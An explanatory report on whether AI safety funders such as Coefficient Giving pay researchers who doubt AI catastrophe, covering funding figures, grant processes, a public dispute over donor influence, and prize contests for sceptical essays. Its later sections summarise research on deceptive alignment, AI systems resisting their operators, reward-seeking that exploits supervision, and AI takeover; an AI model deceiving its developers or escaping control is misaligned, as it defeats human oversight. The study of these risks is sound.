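# Whether AI safety funders pay and hire researchers who doubt AI catastrophe

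## Who pays for AI safety research and what the dispute is about

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the philanthropic money for it comes from a few funders who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Critics say that, because the field depends on these funders, researchers who think the danger is small are shut out or learn to keep quiet. The funders answer that they pay many people who disagree with them. Testing either claim requires specifying what "disagree" means and whose money is at issue.

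### Catastrophic risk and the people who doubt it

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *Navigating Transformative AI*, its AI programme page, names three dangers that could threaten civilisation: misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and drastic change to society. Misuse would include a terrorist group using an AI system to help design a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. Drastic societal change is the vaguest, and could cover a small group seizing power with AI's help.

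A risk estimate, which researchers often call "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, meaning that people lose control of their future and never regain it. These estimates can be hard to compare because one person may be thinking of the next ten years and another of the next two hundred. An estimate of 5% may also assume either that nobody acts or that everybody has tried hard to prevent these outcomes.

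A researcher can think AI catastrophe is unlikely and still agree with the funders. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the original case for the AI programme as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people equals eighty million expected deaths. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and accepts that reasoning has grounds to support the spending. Another who gives the same estimate, but distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, may think the money is wasted.

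"Doubter" here means a researcher who thinks the standard case for AI catastrophe is weak or the probability low. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses that a research team at Open Philanthropy set out to check: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." These hypotheses are a useful guide to the different parts of the case that doubters dispute.

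Some doubters think powerful AI is decades away and that safety work today is premature, because nobody knows what the eventual systems will look like. Recent progress has weakened this view. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that people who expected human-level AI early had predicted events much better than he had, and that he had kept half expecting a slowdown that never came.

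Optimists expect very capable AI, perhaps within a few years, but think it will probably be controllable or beneficial. They might argue that current training methods already work fairly well, or that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix whatever doesn't work.

Other researchers deny that catastrophic harm from AI is a serious possibility at any date. Many of them worry a good deal about AI causing biased decisions, surveillance or lost jobs, and they may regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those problems.

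Some people accept that AI carries some risk but still want faster progress, for instance because each year of delay postpones new medicines. Their risk estimates can match those of the funders' own staff, in which case the two groups disagree about policy. They are doubters only if they also think catastrophe is unlikely, but critics of the funders often count them among the people the funders exclude.

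These groups have different prospects with a safety funder. An optimist may spend a career building tools to monitor AI systems, which is work safety funders are keen to support. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and campaigns against any slowdown might be less welcome than an optimist who puts it at 1%.

### The funders in 2026

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funds most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. The table gives the estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that combines public figures with guesses. It covers only AI safety money and leaves out several funders that each give about $10 million a year or less.

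| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Recommends grants, mostly to Good Ventures |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit |
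| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Spends Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | New platform that several donors share |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Coefficient's billion is planned giving, and the actual amount may be lower. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Smith reported in September that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes. About half of that is for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other half would have to cover farm animals and pandemics as well as AI.

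Longview Philanthropy mainly advises people who give more than $1 million a year. It also does some regranting, which means that donors give it money and it chooses the final recipients. Its *Frontier AI Fund*, for example, raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The $350 million in the table is a rough figure because the bulletin's compiler got it by doubling the growth in Longview's reported total over the first half of 2026.

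The Survival and Flourishing Fund has one donor, Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve assessors, called recommenders, each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant organisation. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software turned both sets of estimates into grant amounts, which Tallinn could then adjust. Recommendations for the round totalled $34.33 million, less than the single grant of about $36.6 million that Coefficient made to Redwood Research, a safety research group, in November 2025.

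Who sits on such a panel matters. The recommenders worked in three groups, and a Cornell University lab for responsible AI got its whole $170,000 from the group assigned to fairness and nothing from the other two. (A zero need not mean disapproval, since an assessor may hold back where a colleague is willing to pay.)

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller, historically giving about $6 million a year in grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its managers closed it in 2026. They write in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that about $2.8 million of the balance goes to existing applications and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million goes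 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also takes open applications.

By the bulletin's numbers, Coefficient's share of the total falls from nearly three quarters in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. Money from other funders grows from roughly $150 million to nearly $800 million, which is the more useful figure for a researcher Coefficient has turned down. Both results are approximate because funders also give to one another, so some rows overlap.

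Separate budgets do not guarantee separate judgement, however. Open Philanthropy gave Longview about $16 million in general support in October 2024. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons. Coefficient's staff also advise more than 20 other donors to AI safety. All the big funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving conceded part of the problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where its staff wrote that the organisation and Good Ventures held a concentrated share of the funding and that other donors could correct their blind spots.

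A far larger change may come from Anthropic, the AI company that listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so this money has barely affected the 2026 figures. It may not bring many new opinions. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, predicts that Anthropic's staff will donate in similar ways because they share a social circle, advisers and a financial stake in the company, though its author grants that they hold diverse views. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz also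 depend heavily on AI.

Foundations that start from other concerns now fund work on AI too. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, with $20 million of exploratory grants in 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* describes Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to provide more than $500 million over five years for work on democracy, labour, education, the arts and security. A researcher who thinks extinction talk is a distraction may have a better chance of funding from these foundations, but an optimist who works on the technical control of AI probably still needs the safety funders.

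### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

Coefficient Giving directs more than half the money. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages for making a grant, though some of Coefficient's funds skip the first.

The process begins when a staff member, the grant investigator, spots a person or organisation that might deserve money, talks to them, and writes up the idea for a manager or another senior colleague. Staff find most grantees this way and only occasionally hold open calls for proposals. The investigator's beliefs probably have the most influence at this stage. An investigator who thinks loss of control is likely will search among people working on that problem, so a doubter can be passed over without ever being refused. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that grantmakers there rarely know any area deeply, which makes it hard for them to build conviction in overlooked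 or "low status" ideas.

The investigation comes next, usually lasting one to three months and taking about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the work is and why it would have an impact. The second question is hard to answer without assumptions about the risk. A project to contain AI systems that resist their operators looks valuable to someone who expects such systems and pointless to someone who does not. Their judgments may be reversed for a study of why such systems are unlikely to appear.

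The investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who decide whether to give conditional approval. They often decide within two weeks, usually without hearing from the applicant again, so an applicant with an unpopular premise depends on the investigator to present the case fairly. Certain senior staff also control small pools of money for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval. They can use this money to back eccentric projects, but also to favour people who share their views.

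Coefficient then formally recommends the grant to an organization that holds the money, such as Good Ventures, which does the legal checks and makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Yet Good Ventures does decline to pursue some opportunities that Coefficient's staff admire. The staff say that certain conservative policy groups, for example, might be a poor fit. Because almost no grants fail at the final stage, the donor's preferences presumably matter earlier, when staff decide which grants to propose.

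After the funder pays out a grant, the investigator typically checks in about every six months. A grantee who wants more money when the grant ends goes through another investigation, covering progress so far and the case for continuing. Grantees know this in advance, so any worry about offending the funder lasts throughout the grant.

### Three separate charges

Critics tend to run together three complaints that need different evidence.

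One claim is that the funders reject doubters' proposals more often than other applicants' proposals. To test it, an investigator would need both the rejected and successful applications, some record of what the applicants believed when they applied, and a way to compare the quality of the proposals. A list of funded doubters is not enough because it leaves out the rejected applications. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which reviewers score the same proposal with different statements of the applicant's views attached, though it would still miss people whom staff never approached.

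Another complaint is that safety organisations have a hiring filter: they hire doubters less often than equally able people who share the usual worries. The effects of such a filter are easy to confuse with those of self-selection. People who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy will seldom apply for jobs preventing it, so even a perfectly fair employer would probably have a staff of believers. Distinguishing the two explanations requires data on applicants, including their views and abilities.

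Individual cases, such as Berger's, are weak evidence on this question. In the 2026 letter he wrote that he was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now runs the organisation, but he spent most of the intervening years on global health and US policy, so his rise reveals little about how an AI team would treat an applicant with the same doubts.

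The remaining complaint is that people who already have grants hide their doubts. This would be a chilling effect, in which people withhold criticism because they fear losing money or work, even if no one would punish them. Evidence for it would come from comparing what the same people say anonymously and under their own names, or before and after they depend on a funder. *EA Funds organisational update* lists more willingness to disagree with Open Philanthropy among the hoped-for benefits of EA Funds separating from it. This suggests that the managers of EA Funds were concerned about the effect, though they did not measure how much anyone was holding back.

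All three charges also have to be judged in light of the funders' mission. A cancer charity that turns down a study of heart disease is not biased against cardiologists. Similarly, a safety funder that prefers work on controlling dangerous AI to work on speeding up AI is pursuing its mission. If doubters propose the latter more often, they will be turned down more often even if no one holds their beliefs against them. A funder would show bias against a belief if two projects served its mission equally well and it preferred the one whose author was more worried about AI.

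Research on whether the danger is real is the hard case. A funder that plans to spend $1 billion a year on a problem has a strong interest in finding out whether it understands the problem correctly, though it could also call such research irrelevant because it makes no AI system safer. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that interest when it set up the team that Carlsmith joined in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its own priorities. However, that team worked inside the organisation, and paying an outsider to argue that those beliefs are mistaken is a harder test of the same interest.

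## What the largest funder says about paying people who disagree

The most direct statement from Coefficient Giving's staff about paying people who disagree dates from November 2024, when the organisation was still Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team recommended grants in AI governance and policy, posted it in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), named after his username on an effective altruism forum, to correct misconceptions about the grants of the organisation's global catastrophic risks team. He wrote that it had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way" about the premises of that work, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. His statement does not cover paying such people to argue against those premises, which is harder for a funder to do.

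### Who the "hundreds" might be

The phrase covers more people than those who doubt AI catastrophe. The team also handled biological threats, so the phrase might include a biologist who thinks an engineered pandemic is unlikely. It might also include someone who considers extinction by AI nearly certain, because that person thinks the risk is higher than the funder does. The word "including" implies that some of the hundreds doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, but these doubters could be anywhere from a handful to most of the group.

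Muehlhauser linked one example and gave no list. He also didn't say how many people had been funded in total, which makes his number hard to interpret. Coefficient's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post, that they had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. A single grant to a university lab or a training programme can support dozens of people, so those grants may well have supported thousands. Three hundred dissenters would be 30% of 1,000 people but 3% of 10,000.

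Muehlhauser was well placed to know, and he made the claim in front of grantees who could have contradicted him, but he also had an obvious interest in making the funder look open-minded. Later, when some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticise the leading AI companies, he posted examples that a colleague had collected. Another user questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser withdrew two writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, because Open Philanthropy had never funded that section. Readers could catch that mistake because he had named people, but they can't check the hundreds without a similar list.

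He disagrees with the doubters. He has written that his own reasoning has led him to think, since 2010, that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses most of their power. He is more agnostic when he takes other people's opinions into account. It is to his credit if he recommends grants to people who think this is wrong, but he and colleagues with similar worries also decide which objections are worth funding.

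### Refusals, and research that takes no side

In the same post, Muehlhauser warned against inferring a motive from a refusal. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. Staff often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or had other priorities that quarter. In a comment after Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient, he added that even groups it rates highly can be short of money. Some could use more money, but not well enough to meet its funding bar, and others are waiting because nobody has time to investigate them.

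This warning is sound advice about a single rejection, because a doubter who receives one can't tell whether their beliefs had anything to do with it. But it doesn't show that beliefs never matter. Checking that would require the records of rejected proposals, which only the funder has.

His account of where the money went is more encouraging for doubters. He wrote that his colleagues were very uncertain about how large the risk from AI is, which dangers are most worrying, when the worst might happen and what would help. So they had put most of their funding in this area into training people and into basic research, such as Epoch AI's work on trends in AI, and relatively little into campaigns for particular remedies.

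Someone who doubts AI catastrophe can do much of this research without pretending to believe in it. Measuring how fast computing power grows, for example, requires no opinion about extinction. But a funder can pay for a lot of neutral data without ever paying someone to attack its assumptions, so this spending is at best indirect evidence that it tolerates disagreement. Some programmes of this kind are also insecure. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned from an open call on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning.

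### What the call for proposals asked of applicants

Coefficient Giving's official wording on disagreement appeared in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which was open by October 2024 and closed on 25 January 2026. Staff wrote that familiarity with the perspective behind their grants "will likely improve applicants' odds of success", and in the same sentence that they expected many strong applicants to "hold views that differ significantly" from those of most of their colleagues working on AI.

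Both statements can be true, because a person can know an argument well and still reject it. Applicants began with a form that took about an hour, and at that stage staff looked mainly at their track record, strategic judgement and "theory of change", an explanation of how the project would make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe. A doubter who knows the funder's reasoning could offer to test a disputed step in it, while one who doesn't might dismiss the whole idea in the opening paragraph and look careless, even if the research was just as good.

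A critic of the catastrophe argument could qualify under the call. The projects staff hoped to support included studies of how strong the evidence is for an important claim about the risks, and arguments that a proposed policy would be unfeasible or unwise. Staff excluded governance work with no major bearing on catastrophic risk, so a researcher who wanted to study biased hiring software could not qualify.

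Still, the preference for familiarity could hurt doubters as a group, because people who find an argument silly seldom read much about it. Suppose 100 believers and 100 equally able doubters apply, and 60 of the believers but only 20 of the doubters know the funder's literature. If reviewers accept 20% of the applicants who know it and 10% of the rest, 16 believers and 12 doubters get grants. In this invented example, the gap appears even if no reviewer objects to anyone's beliefs.

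The suggested reading probably did little to narrow that gap. In an earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy recommended works such as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover. Other items covered timelines, company policies and regulation. The list, which staff described as incomplete, included no work devoted to arguing that the danger is small, so applicants would have learned from it what the reviewers believed but not which objections they respected.

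Hurried reviews may have favored proposals that shared the reviewers' assumptions. By October 2024 the call had attracted more applications than staff could handle, so they warned that they would now reject some proposals they would previously have taken further. They gave most applicants no feedback on the short form. A reviewer in a hurry will probably understand a proposal faster if it starts from shared assumptions, and a doubter whose proposal was misunderstood would seldom find out.

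When Coefficient closed the call, its staff said they would spend more of their time looking for gaps themselves and would probably hold similar calls later. In a newer comment, Muehlhauser explained that staff work out what is missing, sketch a project or organisation to provide it, and recruit a founder. He expected newly hired staff, at least on his team, to spend most of their time on this and on developing strategy. The change probably makes it harder for outsiders with unpopular views to get funding, because they could answer an open call without an invitation but can't easily apply for a project that staff have already designed.

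In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was still using public calls. One of them, *Project Tailwind*, invited founders to start ambitious safety initiatives and opened with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI." An optimist might agree with that, but someone who thinks the worry is mistaken is unlikely to see it as an invitation.

### The donor behind the adviser

Muehlhauser could describe what his colleagues tolerated, but they mostly advise on other people's money. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, made this objection in reply to the 2024 post. He agreed that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but his best guess was that this was "much less true" of Good Ventures. He thought a group that publicly criticised Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well lose its chance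 of a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy was also a risk, though a much smaller one.

A critic of Moskovitz may not doubt AI catastrophe, and a computer scientist could publish many papers against the standard case for catastrophe without mentioning any donor. Another of Habryka's suspicions is more relevant to doubters. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff would tend to misjudge projects on which Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because repeated disagreements would strain a relationship the staff depended on.

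In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and it stopped expanding into new causes by default. For example, it declined to take up the question of whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. The staff apologised to the grantees who lost funding and said that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk.

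The foundation did not publish a full list of the areas it was leaving. In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a commenter quoted an explanation, apparently from Moskovitz, that extra information only gave critics more to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". None of the areas it is known to have left involved research skeptical of AI catastrophe, but researchers with such doubts can't rule out a limit that the donor hasn't disclosed.

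Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account, and his comments on the 2024 decision now appear as anonymous. In comments that are evidently his, he wrote that every cause took some of his energy, and that he found it harder to give that energy to causes he lacked conviction in. He also accepted Habryka's account that his decisions had caused a chilling effect, apparently among Open Philanthropy's own staff, and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's impression, though, and was discussing his funding choices in general, so his concession does not establish that anyone hid doubts about AI risk.

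Habryka developed the argument in a podcast interview, Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He mainly claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this sharply narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided and said that Habryka was unhappy about that too. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

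Habryka also had a grievance, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of Lightcone's programmes apart from LessWrong. Still, his account suggests which doubters would have trouble. A cautious professor who puts the risk at 1% poses little threat to a donor's reputation and might even improve it, while a combative campaigner with the same estimate could damage it. Moskovitz's own opinions may matter as well. A New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reported that he had repeatedly worried on social media that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control.

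The clearest limit the funder admitted was political. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser called this far from the truth, but confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He didn't specify which kinds, and said that the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. He added that Good Ventures could still fund work that engaged Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place technology experts in government.

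He also argued that the limit made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars for right-of-centre groups, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found few worth supporting after years of searching. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do good work in this area, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The same could happen with researchers who doubt AI catastrophe. Staff might sincerely report that they had looked for good sceptical proposals and found few, when the number they found depended on whom they knew and what they counted as useful.

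In October 2025 Good Ventures relaxed several of these limits. It became willing to support work on digital minds and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups, case by case. A free-market researcher who opposes AI regulation and also doubts the catastrophe argument therefore has a better chance of a grant than in 2024, but if turned down may still find it hard to tell which opinion was the reason.

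### Whether other donors can fill the gap

The donor's preferences matter less if rejected groups can easily find money elsewhere. Muehlhauser wrote that in the past year Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks, including some to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. He acknowledged that these donors declined most of his colleagues' recommendations. Habryka guessed that most projects unsuited to Good Ventures never found another funder, but he said he didn't know and wouldn't be surprised if 60% did find one.

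They disagreed more sharply about Good Ventures' share of the money. Habryka put it at 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90%, excluding grants that other donors would have made anyway. He conceded that it could be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less well.

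When Muehlhauser pointed to a large project with several donors, Habryka assumed that donors other than Good Ventures were paying about $20 million a year and credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million. Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so Open Philanthropy would need three such projects to bring the share from other donors to about 5%.

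The two men were partly measuring different things, since Habryka's $600 million covered every cause, including global health, and Muehlhauser was thinking particularly of AI policy. In the earlier version of the call for proposals, Open Philanthropy estimated that the other donors it advised would give more than $50 million to AI safety in 2024, when total philanthropy in the field was probably below $200 million a year. If those estimates are right, these donors supplied at least a quarter of the total, so 95% looks too high for Good Ventures' share of AI safety money. The estimates don't settle the bet, because some of the $50 million would have gone to the same groups without Open Philanthropy's advice.

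In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, and the amount from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled. Its staff expected dozens of other funders to add to Good Ventures' AI grants in 2026, and some of them can give billions over time. Coefficient has also occasionally matched outside donations one for one to encourage grantees to find more donors, so a doubter who attracts no other donor would miss out on the matching money too.

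Having more donors will help researchers who doubt AI catastrophe only if some of those donors are open to such doubts. Staff said the philanthropists who might see applications to the governance call had expressed concern to them about catastrophic risks from AI. Each had their own preferences and restrictions, and in 2024 most were interested in only a narrow range of projects. Muehlhauser ranked Good Ventures among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his colleagues advised.

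## Prizes for arguments against the funders' own views

Two safety-aligned funders have offered prizes for arguments that they are wrong about AI. The FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced the larger prize in September 2022 and collapsed with the exchange seven weeks later. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, and the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy's own staff.

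### The Future Fund's $1.5 million offer

The Future Fund's managers thought AI would probably change this century more than anything else, but they admitted that their interest in it depended on difficult judgement calls that few outsiders had examined. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote that their concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow". They published three estimates and offered money for analysis that changed those estimates by enough. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

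| Claim | Estimate in 2022 | Change needed for $500,000 | Change needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | Not offered |

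The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and his colleagues did not necessarily share them. The managers hoped such large prizes would attract experts who thought the subject was silly and had never bothered to explain why.

Entrants could also win without changing anyone's estimate. The fund offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one. If nobody won the big prizes, the fund would still award at least six smaller ones, worth $195,000 in total.

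The managers accepted that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety to admit a mistake. So they arranged for the company Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000.

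But the managers didn't promise to read every entry and planned to rely partly on people they trusted to tell them which ones deserved attention. An unknown critic could therefore have lost because none of those people recommended the essay. The philosopher David Thorstad asked the managers to add judges who worried less about AI than most effective altruists do, because people find it hard to assess views very different from their own.

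The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead then wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes, and nobody found out how the judges would have behaved. Some well-known doubters had taken an interest. Posts tagged for the prize on the AI Alignment Forum (*Future Fund Worldview Prize*) include Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on why AI won't take over the world through superior long-term planning.

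### How Open Philanthropy ran its contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes totaling $225,000, only slightly more than the Future Fund's guaranteed minimum. There were two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000 (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Each entrant had to address either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely loss of control over it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070.

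Any adult could enter except Open Philanthropy's staff, their immediate families and people in a few jurisdictions. Entries had to be in English and submitted by 31 May. Open Philanthropy accepted work first published on or after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, so people who had written for that competition could submit the same essay.

The judges were staff and contractors, and Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their arguments to one judge's beliefs. The judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45% and the chance of catastrophe at about 5% to 50%, so even the least worried of them thought the danger was substantial.

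Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, the judges would choose at least 24 finalists after a first round in which they did not know who had written each entry. They would give each entry up to ten points for changing their beliefs and up to ten for clarifying the concepts, with the first score counting for 67% of the total. Open Philanthropy would award the prizes to the entries with the highest totals, even if no judge became much less worried.

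Two other rules might have put off outsiders. Entrants had to show that they had read and critically engaged with the relevant academic literature, and their essays could not disparage Open Philanthropy or its staff. The second rule looks like standard legal wording, and an essay could call the staff's conclusions completely wrong without breaking it. But it prevented entrants from arguing that the funder's own biases explained its beliefs about AI.

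Thorstad asked again for outside judges, arguing that a foundation would ordinarily put no more than one or two of its own people on such a panel. Jason Schukraft, who announced the contest with Peter Favaloro, replied that he shared the concern about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and he worried that judges might miss an excellent point in an unfamiliar style. But he wanted entries that would change the staff's thinking, and he thought an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view.

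Thorstad's panel would probably have been better at finding the truth about AI. But decisions by inside judges are more useful for finding out whether the funder rewards dissent, because outsiders could have given the money to doubters without the staff conceding anything.

### What the six winners argued

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), published that September, lists six winners and a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute. One winning essay argued that AI would arrive later than people expected, and the other five argued that some part of the danger was smaller than people feared.

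The argument for later AI came from the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who shared a first prize for *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that market prices reflect the available information.) They reasoned that people who expect to soon be very rich or dead have little reason to save, so fewer people lend and interest rates rise. A standard formula for this is r = ρ + σg. Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including their chance of dying, σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending, and g is economic growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and the "explosive" growth of 30% that some people expect from AI gives 31%.

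The actual US rate on 30-year bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The economists concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. A reply, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argued that investors who foresaw early AI couldn't benefit from betting on it, because by the time the bet paid off everyone would be dead or so rich that the profit wouldn't matter. In any case, the economists' argument gives no reassurance about AI safety, since fear of extinction should raise rates too.

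Pope (2023) won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues for lower risk. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when AI abilities leap ahead and safety methods stop working. People often support the idea by citing how suddenly humans outpaced other animals. Pope replied that the human leap had a special cause. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but human culture let each generation keep some of what the last one had learned. He roughly calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

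Pope argued that AI developers have no similar reserve to unlock, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly. He thought progress might still speed up suddenly, for example if AI took over AI research, but he expected safety techniques to keep working. One critic, Max H, replied under Schukraft's announcement that a human-level AI could think about its own training and deceive people, and that this requires no great leap.

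A second prize went to Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Deceptive alignment means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue different goals later. This requires long-term goals and an understanding that it is in training. Wheaton argued that a language model will normally learn what its developers want before it develops either, because its training starts with a vast amount of human text. Further training can then give it the right goal before it has a conflicting one to protect. This is also an argument for lower risk, but Wheaton left out systems that seek reward directly by exploiting mistakes in human supervision.

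*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), which won the other second prize, compares superhuman AI with past events, such as the appearance of a more intelligent species or inventions that seemed threatening at the time. Averages of these comparisons give a chance of about 0.03% to 4% that AI causes human extinction by 2070. They also suggest that AI would come to control about 16% to 26% of humanity's resources.

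Freitas-Groff thought that overall existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between those two ranges. That overlaps with the judges' own estimates, so the essay clearly argues for lower risk only in the case of extinction. He also presented the figures as a non-speculative reason to take AI seriously.

Michael Cohen won a third prize for an essay on systems that learn to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) later developed it into *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in an academic magazine. The essay's main argument is that no human has ever killed everyone, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. Cohen then rebutted six arguments for expecting disaster, most of which involve some part of the imitator starting to make its own plans.

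This lowers the estimated risk from one type of AI, and the leading systems are no longer of that type. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the most advanced language models are reinforcement learners, meaning developers train them to earn rewards. They also wrote that a common way of keeping such systems close to a trusted imitator can fail. Cohen is therefore a poor example of a researcher who doubts AI catastrophe in general.

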